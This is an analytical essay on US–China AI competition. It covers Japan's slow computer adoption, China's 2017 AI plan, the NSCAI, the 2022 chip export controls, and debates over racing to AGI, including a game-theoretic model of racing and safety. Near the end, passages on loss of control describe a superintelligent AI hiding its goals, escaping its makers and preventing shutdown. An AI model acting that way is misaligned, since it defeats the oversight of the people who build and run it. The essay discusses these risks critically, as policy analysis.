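This is good evidence against the leading-sector account, since Japan had done what that account recommends. Some of its supporters reply that the leading sector had changed by the 1990s, from memory chips and televisions to software and processor design, where Microsoft and Intel dominated. Ding answers that having large producers does not guarantee that a technology is widely used, and that both companies often withheld their technical plans from the firms that needed to build on them. The theory also cannot predict a winner if people can identify the leading sector only after they know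 which country won. Critics make a similar complaint about Ding's choice of general-purpose technologies.

#### Software engineers

Ding attributes Japan's slow adoption largely to a shortage of software engineers. The University of Tokyo created a computer science department in 1991, 26 years after Stanford. The number of American undergraduate degrees in the subject more than tripled between 1979 and 1989. Japan's education ministry controlled universities closely, which made it hard for them to start new departments or work with companies. In both 1997 and 2007, Japan's main computing society modelled its curriculum on an American one that was six years old. The United States also recruited programmers from abroad.

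Ding takes his figures from Ashish Arora and colleagues, who added up each country's new computing graduates and the foreign workers entering the field. They found that the American inflow was 68% larger than Japan's in 1995 and nearly three times as large in 2001. These figures support Ding less than he suggests. The United States had about twice as many people as Japan, so in 1995 Japan was adding more computing workers per head. Arora's team probably overcounted foreign recruits in Japan, but only a large overcount would reverse this. The United States was ahead per head by 2001, but its productivity surge had begun several years earlier and may itself have attracted people into computing.

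The skills argument explains one mistake of the time. In two State of the Union addresses, President Reagan repeated the popular belief that Japan's manufacturing success came from having more engineers. That comparison of engineers left out programmers and systems analysts, whose numbers in the United States had roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982.

The gap has other explanations. The collapse of Japan's share and property prices in the early 1990s left its banks with bad loans, and Ding told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. European countries also kept up with the United States in making computers but not in using them, so the cause may lie partly in something unusual about American business. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in 2012 that American-owned businesses in Britain got more out of computers than other businesses there,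 and linked this to how they managed staff. The American-owned businesses hired from the same British labour market as their competitors, so a larger supply of programmers cannot account for the difference.

### Kang's objection

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book, David Kang, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern California, argued that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. He put Japan's population in the 1990s at 130 million and America's at 350 million, so the Japanese would have needed about three times the American income per head to have an equally large economy. The American population was actually about 250 million at the start of the decade, but the Japanese would still have needed about twice the American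 income. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per head to have an equally large economy.

Ding replied that he is interested in productivity among great powers, which he defines by both the size and the efficiency of their economies. Populous countries also have to spend more on welfare and internal security. He wrote that Japan was a serious challenger in the early 1990s because its income per head peaked at about 85% of America's and its total output reached 71%. He put China's output at about 65% of America's in 2025 and concluded that China has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

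The figures of 85% for Japan's income per head and 71% for its total output, both relative to America's, are inconsistent, because a country with half as many people and 85% of the income per head would produce about 43% as much. The 85% probably adjusts for price differences between the countries, while the 71% converts yen to dollars at the exchange rate of the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong. The choice of measure affects the comparison with China. Adjusted for prices, China's total output passed America's in 2014, while Japan's never reached half. China is much further behind in income per head than Japan was, at about 30% of the American level in 2018.

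Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the largest economy. But Japan's smaller population does not explain why its productivity stopped catching up in the 1990s, since Japan was also much smaller when it was catching up fast. Kang's other argument, that Japan became complacent and put off reforms, addresses this better. He calculates that Japan's economy grew by 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3% a year, it would have been nearly twice as large by 2019. Some of the shortfall comes from ageing, because Japan's working-age population began to shrink in the mid-1990s. Complacency and slow adoption may also overlap, since a company that avoids reorganising will gain little from its computers.

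### What the alarms produced

The response to Sputnik did lasting good, even though the fears behind it were exaggerated. ARPA, created amid alarm about Soviet rockets, helped build centres of excellence in computer science from the 1960s, which spread the new skills to other universities and to industry. This helped train the workforce that Ding credits with keeping the United States ahead of Japan. The education act's loans and fellowships were also useful whether or not there was a missile gap, because they paid for skills that people could use in many jobs.

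It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. In 1955, two large telephone networks already wanted nearly ten times as many of Bell's transistors as all military projects combined. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg think it was a coincidence that the government was such an important early customer for semiconductors. Other scholars think commercial development would have come much later without military money. The case for ARPA's influence is stronger in university computer science, where companies had less reason to pay for training that would also benefit their competitors.

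The measures against Japan had a narrower purpose, to protect and improve American chipmaking. American firms regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s, though Intel's success in processors and South Korean competition in memory chips also contributed. But the 1986 agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, so American computer makers, who had to buy them, paid more. Ding sees this as the wrong tradeoff, because higher chip prices made computers more expensive for the businesses that used them.

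## How AI came to be described as a race with China, 2017–2022

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. The table lists its goals for three dates, taken from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

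| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some world-leading technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and uses, making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

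A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

The plan draws on both accounts of technology and power. The phrase "first-mover advantage" belongs to the leading-sector account, but the plan also emphasizes adoption. It projects that by 2030 related industries will be ten times as large as the AI industry itself, and it calls for AI in factories, hospitals, courts and services for an ageing population. It acknowledges that China lacked major original results, high-end chips and enough top researchers. The chapters on strategy and goals do not name the United States, though they note that developed countries were publishing AI strategies. The Obama White House had released one in October 2016.

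The translators warned against reading too much into the document. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because it listed many aims and said little about how to reach them. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the plan as a bid for world domination, since Chinese officials were mainly worried about domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry had pushed for the plan partly to stay relevant while private companies did most of the work. Their colleague Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States.

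### American reactions

Americans paid most attention to the 2030 goal, which *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) called "attention-grabbing". The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a line people have quoted ever since.

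American paraphrases of China's goal became simpler over time. By 2019 American writers were saying that China meant to be the global leader in AI by 2030, and in 2021 a federal commission told Congress that China meant to surpass the United States within a decade. Both paraphrases are reasonable, since China could hardly become the world's primary centre of AI innovation without overtaking the United States. But they leave out much of what the State Council wanted AI for, including its use in hospitals, factories and pensions.

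Company leaders were already citing competition with China in their dealings with the government. *The New Yorker* later reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

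Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known early argument that restricting American technology companies would help their Chinese competitors. In April 2018 the Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, but said American firms needed room to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg made the same point in 2019, when she said nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. Chinese regulators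 later moved against Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened the comparison.

Zuckerberg wanted the government to leave technology companies alone, but the Pentagon wanted their help. In June 2018, after employees protested, Google said it would not renew a contract to help the military analyse drone footage. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the armed forces, and in November 2019 he said that the first nation to harness AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years.

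Journalists had adopted harsher terms by then. He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*, which said that talk of a new arms race over AI was pervasive in American media by that summer. The paper distinguishes "arms race" and "cold war" from "race" and "competition". The first two present the other country as a threat to national security serious enough to justify exceptional measures. Politicians and companies have often used all these terms interchangeably, so an argument about market share can turn into one about survival.

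### Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers*, in which he argued that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. The main discovery was deep learning, in which programs learn patterns from many examples, and researchers in North America and Britain had done most of that work. Lee compared deep learning to electricity. He thought that because researchers published their methods openly, competent engineers anywhere could now apply them to lending, medical diagnosis or driving.

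Lee argued that a program built by average engineers would beat one built by leading scientists if it had learned from much more data. People in China produced enormous amounts of such data by paying for meals, taxis and rented bicycles with their phones. Lee added that Chinese entrepreneurs were used to ruthless competition and that the government was eager to help. He concluded that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI.

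Ding shares Lee's emphasis on adoption but expects the United States to benefit more. Lee was looking about five years ahead at fast-growing technology companies, many of them selling to consumers, while Ding looks decades ahead at ordinary firms in every industry, including the many that are slow to buy software. Lee considered data the scarce resource and assumed that China had plenty of capable engineers. Ding thinks the scarce resources are a wide supply of engineers and links between universities and firms, and that China is weaker in both.

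Lee's forecasts bring his view closer to Ding's. He divided AI into four kinds and gave odds for each. For AI that recognises faces and speech, he put China ahead by 60 to 40 and expected 80 to 20 within five years. But for business AI, which finds patterns in companies' existing records, he put the United States ahead by 90 to 10 and expected it still to lead by 70 to 30. His reason was that Chinese companies had never widely adopted business software or kept their records in a standard form. This is close to what Ding means by a diffusion deficit, and business AI is the kind whose spread most resembles that of machine tools or computers.

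Lee's claim that the age of discovery was over has held up poorly. He acknowledged that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning could change the outlook, but he expected such breakthroughs to be rare. Large language models arrived soon afterwards. Developers trained them mainly on public internet text, so private records of meals and bicycle rides gave China less of an advantage than he had predicted.

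### Early warnings about the framing

The first detailed criticism of the race framing came out in early 2018, before most of these statements. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), distinguished three dangers.

The first risk comes from the rhetoric alone, even if nobody is racing. People who believe a rival is about to win have little patience for a slow public discussion of what AI should be for and who should oversee it. Talk of victory also makes researchers and officials in different countries less willing to speak to one another, and it may start an actual race.

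An actual race would bring further dangers, whoever won it. Companies and governments would have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the fear of falling behind could increase the risk of armed conflict. A victory would also be dangerous, because if AI is as powerful as the people racing for it believe, the winner would hold power over everyone else with few checks on its use. So a person could object to the rhetoric without believing there is a race, or welcome an American victory in principle and still worry about what the winning government or company would do.

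Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that governments could instead describe AI development as a shared project for the global good. They could also emphasise cooperation on safety, as AI enters systems whose failures can kill people in every country, or present responsible development as a competitive advantage, because the public will prefer products it trusts. Companies would probably accept this last description most readily, because it keeps the competition but changes what competitors are rewarded for.

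Others soon made similar arguments. Chris Meserole wrote in Lawfare in November 2018 that AI might produce a new security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response that leaves both less safe. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the main danger was that fear of losing would lead every country to field unsafe systems. Thilo Hagendorff, who reviewed AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), thought that a race made precautions less likely whether it was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

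These writers were reasoning about the possible effects of race language, which none of them could measure. Their critics could point to the opposite danger. Michael Horowitz, whom He and Heeks cite, warned in 2018 that the United States might take its military superiority for granted, as the British navy did before aircraft carriers changed naval warfare. If a rival is building better weapons, avoiding the word "race" will not stop it.

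Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The 2017 plan supports this claim, since superintelligence is not among its goals. But Chinese officials had announced their goal of leading the world in AI before most American officials were talking about a race.

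### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the commission while chairing a Pentagon advisory board, as Inside Defense reported. His deputy was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. Other commissioners included Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing to the government, so they stood to gain if it bought more AI.

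The commissioners published their conclusions in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which they described as America's peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. NSCAI's *Final Report* referred to a "race for AI supremacy" and to significant first-mover advantages. It described AI as not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity, though it then quoted Thomas Edison on electricity to explain what AI would do. A 2018 CNAS report, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, had called AI more like electricity than like any particular weapon.

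The recommendations pay more attention to adoption and skills than this language suggests. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, asked Congress to:

- make the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI widely by 2025;
- double federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026;
- found a digital academy to train government technologists, and admit more skilled immigrants;
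- pass a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law that followed Sputnik;
- pay for American chip factories, and keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

They called the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to military readiness, which is consistent with Ding's argument. But they mostly had in mind adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers. For the wider economy, they mainly proposed research money, shared computing and regional clusters of firms, and said little about how an ordinary manufacturer would start using AI.

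The commissioners also wrote in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* that export controls should deny competitors particular equipment and slow their efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies. They advised the United States to agree with the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make the most advanced chipmaking machines, to refuse China those machines.

### The chip controls of October 2022

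On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. An AI chip needed a licence if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second work out to 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. This second speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia soon offered China a version with slower connections, which BIS restricted in 2023.

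The other rules concerned chip factories in China. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed licences to supply factories making advanced processors (16 or 14 nanometres and below) or advanced memory chips. BIS would normally refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories in person. Like Britain's bans before 1825, the American rules covered both machinery and skilled people. The Netherlands and Japan did not announce matching restrictions until 2023.

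The stated reasons were mainly military. BIS said that China used these chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The rules also applied to civilian buyers, which BIS (2022) justified in the text of the rule by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. BIS was acting under a law that authorises controls for national security and foreign policy, so it would probably have given such reasons whatever other aims officials had.

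Race reasoning is clearer in what officials said around the time of the rules. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This went beyond the commission, which had asked for a lead of two generations. BIS officials cited Sullivan's aim when they explained the controls at a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a summary by the law firm Covington, called the approach "technology containment".

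It is less clear that officials were thinking about AGI. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's chip policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It names several officials behind the controls, including Jason Matheny, a former NSCAI commissioner who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. But most of its evidence about AGI concerns the period after ChatGPT's release, which came nearly two months after the rules. The limits on memory chips also extend well beyond AI. The public record fits a simpler explanation better, that officials wanted the widest possible military and technological lead and saw chips as the easiest place to get it.

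Congress acted much faster on chips than on skills. In August 2022 it set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, slightly more than the commission's estimate of $35 billion. By the end of that year it had not created the digital academy or passed a second education act.

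## The argument for reaching AGI first, 2022–2024, and the answers to it

In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Americans came to think that the United States had to build AGI before China did, and that a general lead in AI was not enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed case for reaching AGI first. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he said, because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and started a fund to invest in AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", quoted in Transformer, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority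 (the stick)" and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the carrot). The following month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended its "Manhattan Project-like program" to Congress.

Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI is only a few years away.
2. AGI will speed up its own improvement, so superintelligence will follow soon afterwards.
3. The first country to get there will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly.
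4. It would be worse for China to have that advantage than for the United States to have it.

This is the leading-sector account in an extreme form. Ding's objection that a technology's gains come mostly from its slow spread through ordinary firms has less force here, because Aschenbrenner thinks a few companies could take the decisive step by automating AI research alone, without waiting for the rest of the economy.

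### How soon and how fast

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's abstract of a talk he gave there, Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. Together they were growing about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-school student. Extrapolating from this progress, he argued that another jump of that size would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

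Most experts expected AGI much later than Aschenbrenner did. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Aschenbrenner's forecast looks better now than when he made it. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had barely been able to program four years earlier but now wrote most of the leading AI companies' software. He expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trend lasted another year or two.

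The claim about self-improvement is more speculative. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of the essays, Aschenbrenner calculated that by 2027 the industry would have enough chips to run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers. They would need no robots or laboratories, because AI research happens on computers. He thought they could make a decade's algorithmic progress within a year, which at the existing rate would be a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

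He allowed for several bottlenecks, the worst being that automated researchers would have no more compute for experiments than human ones. He therefore assumed that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster. He also passed on an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. If the reason is that they lack compute, millions of automated researchers might have the same problem.

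The speed determines how much a lead matters. At the ordinary rate, a company six months ahead has algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. In the year Aschenbrenner describes, the same lead would make them about 300 times as efficient. The rival could still go through the same process six months later and close most of the gap once the leader slowed down. The leader would therefore have great superiority for a limited time, and its government would have to use that time to make the advantage last.

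Arbel and Tokson, the law professors who deny that there is a race, doubt that the gap would grow so large. They expect diminishing returns, with progress eventually limited by hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may be stronger. They overstate the point about electricity when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total. Aschenbrenner's version, that China built about as much as the whole American grid over a decade, is closer to the truth. (A later section looks at how much AI already speeds up AI research.)

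### Whether a lead could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner's main example of it in *The Free World Must Prevail* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

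In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Even a few months might be enough if the leader could shut down its enemy's forces by hacking. He also expects the leader could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

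All twelve USCC commissioners approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which argued more briefly that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. They asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders before others. Their plan was therefore closer to a very large purchase from private firms than to the Manhattan Project, in which the government ran secret laboratories. They defined AGI as AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Their key findings on AI in China mention economic growth, unmanned weapons and military decision-making, but no Chinese programme to build AGI.

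The Gulf War shows how better technology wins battles, but it is a poor example of lasting dominance, because Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years, until the United States invaded and occupied the country. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. China does, and an attacker would have to be nearly certain of destroying all of them, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several American cities. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, and Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to hackable networks. Nobody can test these predictions in advance, which is a reason for caution on both sides.

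Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that leads in AI do not last, because knowledge spreads. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Sometimes knowing that a method works is enough for a competitor to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, but did not explain how it had made the model. DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

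Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two strong counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Both have given their makers leads lasting decades. Arbel and Tokson explain that those leads depend on huge factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while advances in AI travel through papers, products and people who change jobs. This is only partly convincing, because chipmakers need the lithography machines to make the best AI chips. A country that can't buy them may learn every new method and still lack the compute to use it at full scale. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 made algorithms matter more relative to compute, which helped Chinese companies.

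Aschenbrenner also thinks knowledge leaks. He wrote that a one-hour call could convey the key algorithms and that China could easily infiltrate American companies, so he concluded that the companies should lock down their research. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a government could stop the leaks, and whether a lead would matter if it couldn't. Aschenbrenner can answer that a four-month lead is enough if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in those months. Amodei likewise said that even a temporary advantage would serve the coalition's purpose.

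But this reply creates a problem for the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it has time to slow down and make its systems safe. With a two-month lead, he wrote, "we have no margin at all for safety". In November 2025, Kahl estimated the actual gap at about six months. If a short lead is decisive, both countries have the strongest reason to hurry when hurrying is most dangerous.

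#### Economic lock-in

A commercial lead looks even less durable. Arbel and Tokson point out that users switch between models according to price and convenience, and that the companies change places on the leaderboards every month. AI products also have few network effects. Unlike a telephone network, they do not become much more useful to each customer as others join. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are good arguments on the other side, since companies may yet find ways to keep customers.

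Aschenbrenner's economic argument depends on faster growth, not on loyal customers. He thinks robots that build more robots could raise growth to tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, a two-year head start makes a country's economy 69% larger than it would otherwise be, and the country keeps this advantage over the follower for as long as both grow at that rate. At 3% a year, the same head start adds only 6%. An economic first-mover advantage this large therefore requires faster growth than any large economy has ever had.

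### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Aschenbrenner opposes a Chinese lead because he thinks AGI could make dictatorship permanent. Every past dictator needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup, but a ruler with robot police, automated surveillance and accurate lie detectors would not depend on them. Anthropic also argues that dependence on human enforcers has limited authoritarian governments. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracies because he is unsure what the right values are and democracies are better at correcting their mistakes, not simply because he thinks American values are better.

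*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, questions whether AI-enabled repression in China threatens anyone outside the country. Amodei had conceded that the Chinese people were its most likely victims. The essay argues that Americans should ask whether a government is aggressive abroad, and that an autocracy need not be. This separates domestic repression from foreign aggression, which Aschenbrenner tends to treat together. Repression in China would be terrible for over a billion people, and anyone who cares about them has a reason to prefer an American lead. But it is not evidence that China would use superintelligence to conquer other countries. China's claim to Taiwan, which Aschenbrenner also mentions, is better evidence of that.

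An American lead has dangers of the same kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by the political scientist Matthew Rendall and two colleagues, includes the objection that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. In January 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei argued that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them resemble their autocratic rivals. In June he warned that a democratic government could entrench itself with an automated drone army that obeyed unlawful orders. Preferring an American lead is still reasonable, but only if American courts and legislators keep control of the technology.

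The argument for reaching AGI first also assumes that somebody would control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied to Amodei in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against American security interests whatever one thought of China. Nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, he argued, and if the first one escaped its makers, it would matter little which country they came from.

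### A model of racing and safety

Competitors can make that outcome more likely by skimping on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

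Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The rival can then do one of two things:

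- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the rival's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d*/*e*. So the most safety the leader can afford without tempting its rival to overtake is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

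| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams have the same skill and technology in every row. Only their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing to each other, changes. Politicians who persuade both countries that the other's victory would be a catastrophe could therefore make a disaster more likely, even if the technology stays the same. Aschenbrenner wrote that if America and its allies lose the race, "we risk it all", which corresponds to an enmity close to 1.

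By the same formula, exaggerating how close the rival is does similar harm. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.8, but only 0.2 if both sides wrongly believe the lead is 0.1. Americans made this kind of mistake about Soviet missiles in 1960.

The model also supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a longer lead, since doubling *d* doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, until that level reaches 1. Milder language is an improvement only if it corrects an exaggeration. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, then *e* is 1 regardless of how people describe it.

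Information can also increase the danger. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, the chance of disaster is 70%. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages 80%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. This complicates arms control, which requires each side to know what the other is doing, although an agreement that both sides kept could more than offset the added danger.

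Armstrong and colleagues' highly simplified model assumes that the first AI settles everything, which Arbel and Tokson dispute, and leaves out war and sabotage. It also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although a company may win customers by being more reliable. The model explains why a cautious team might take risks it would rather avoid, but it does not predict how likely a disaster is.

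### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to AGI. The simplest is that the United States might lose. Aschenbrenner himself described how China could win by building power plants faster, making enough older-generation chips and stealing the algorithms or a finished model. China might not make that effort unless it believed it was in a race, so American talk of a race could lead China to compete.

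The security dilemma helps to explain the danger of war. Suppose the United States builds data centres and restricts chip sales because it fears Chinese AI. Chinese officials cannot see that motive and believe their rival is trying to gain a permanent advantage, so they spend more. American officials then take that spending as proof that their fear was justified. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

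AI makes the dilemma worse because governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles. Each side could overestimate its strength and think it would win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months might attack first or, to avoid being caught by surprise, let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for a crisis.

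Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous".

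Some former advocates of racing have become alarmed. Eric Schmidt told Congress in 2021 that America must win. Four years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he warned with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, that destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of a great-power war (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They also feared that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, and compared this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

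Loss of control is the danger with no precedent in earlier arms races. AI companies train their systems by rewarding behaviour they like, which does not tell them what goals a system has acquired. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm people as a side effect of pursuing them, and would have reason to hide its goals and prevent anyone from switching it off. In the 2023 survey, 40% of researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043. A race would leave less time to solve this problem. It would also make the conduct of the least cautious developer matter more, since a single developer that succeeded carelessly could cause the harm.

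### Whether restraint is possible

Advocates of racing can reply that holding back would not remove these dangers, because rivals may race anyway. The model supports this. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader alone raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.6. The rival then overtakes with a safety of just under 0.4, so the leader loses and the chance of disaster stays the same. Unilateral caution helps only if the rival is not really racing or minds losing less. Whether China is trying to build AGI is therefore crucial, and the next section takes up that question.

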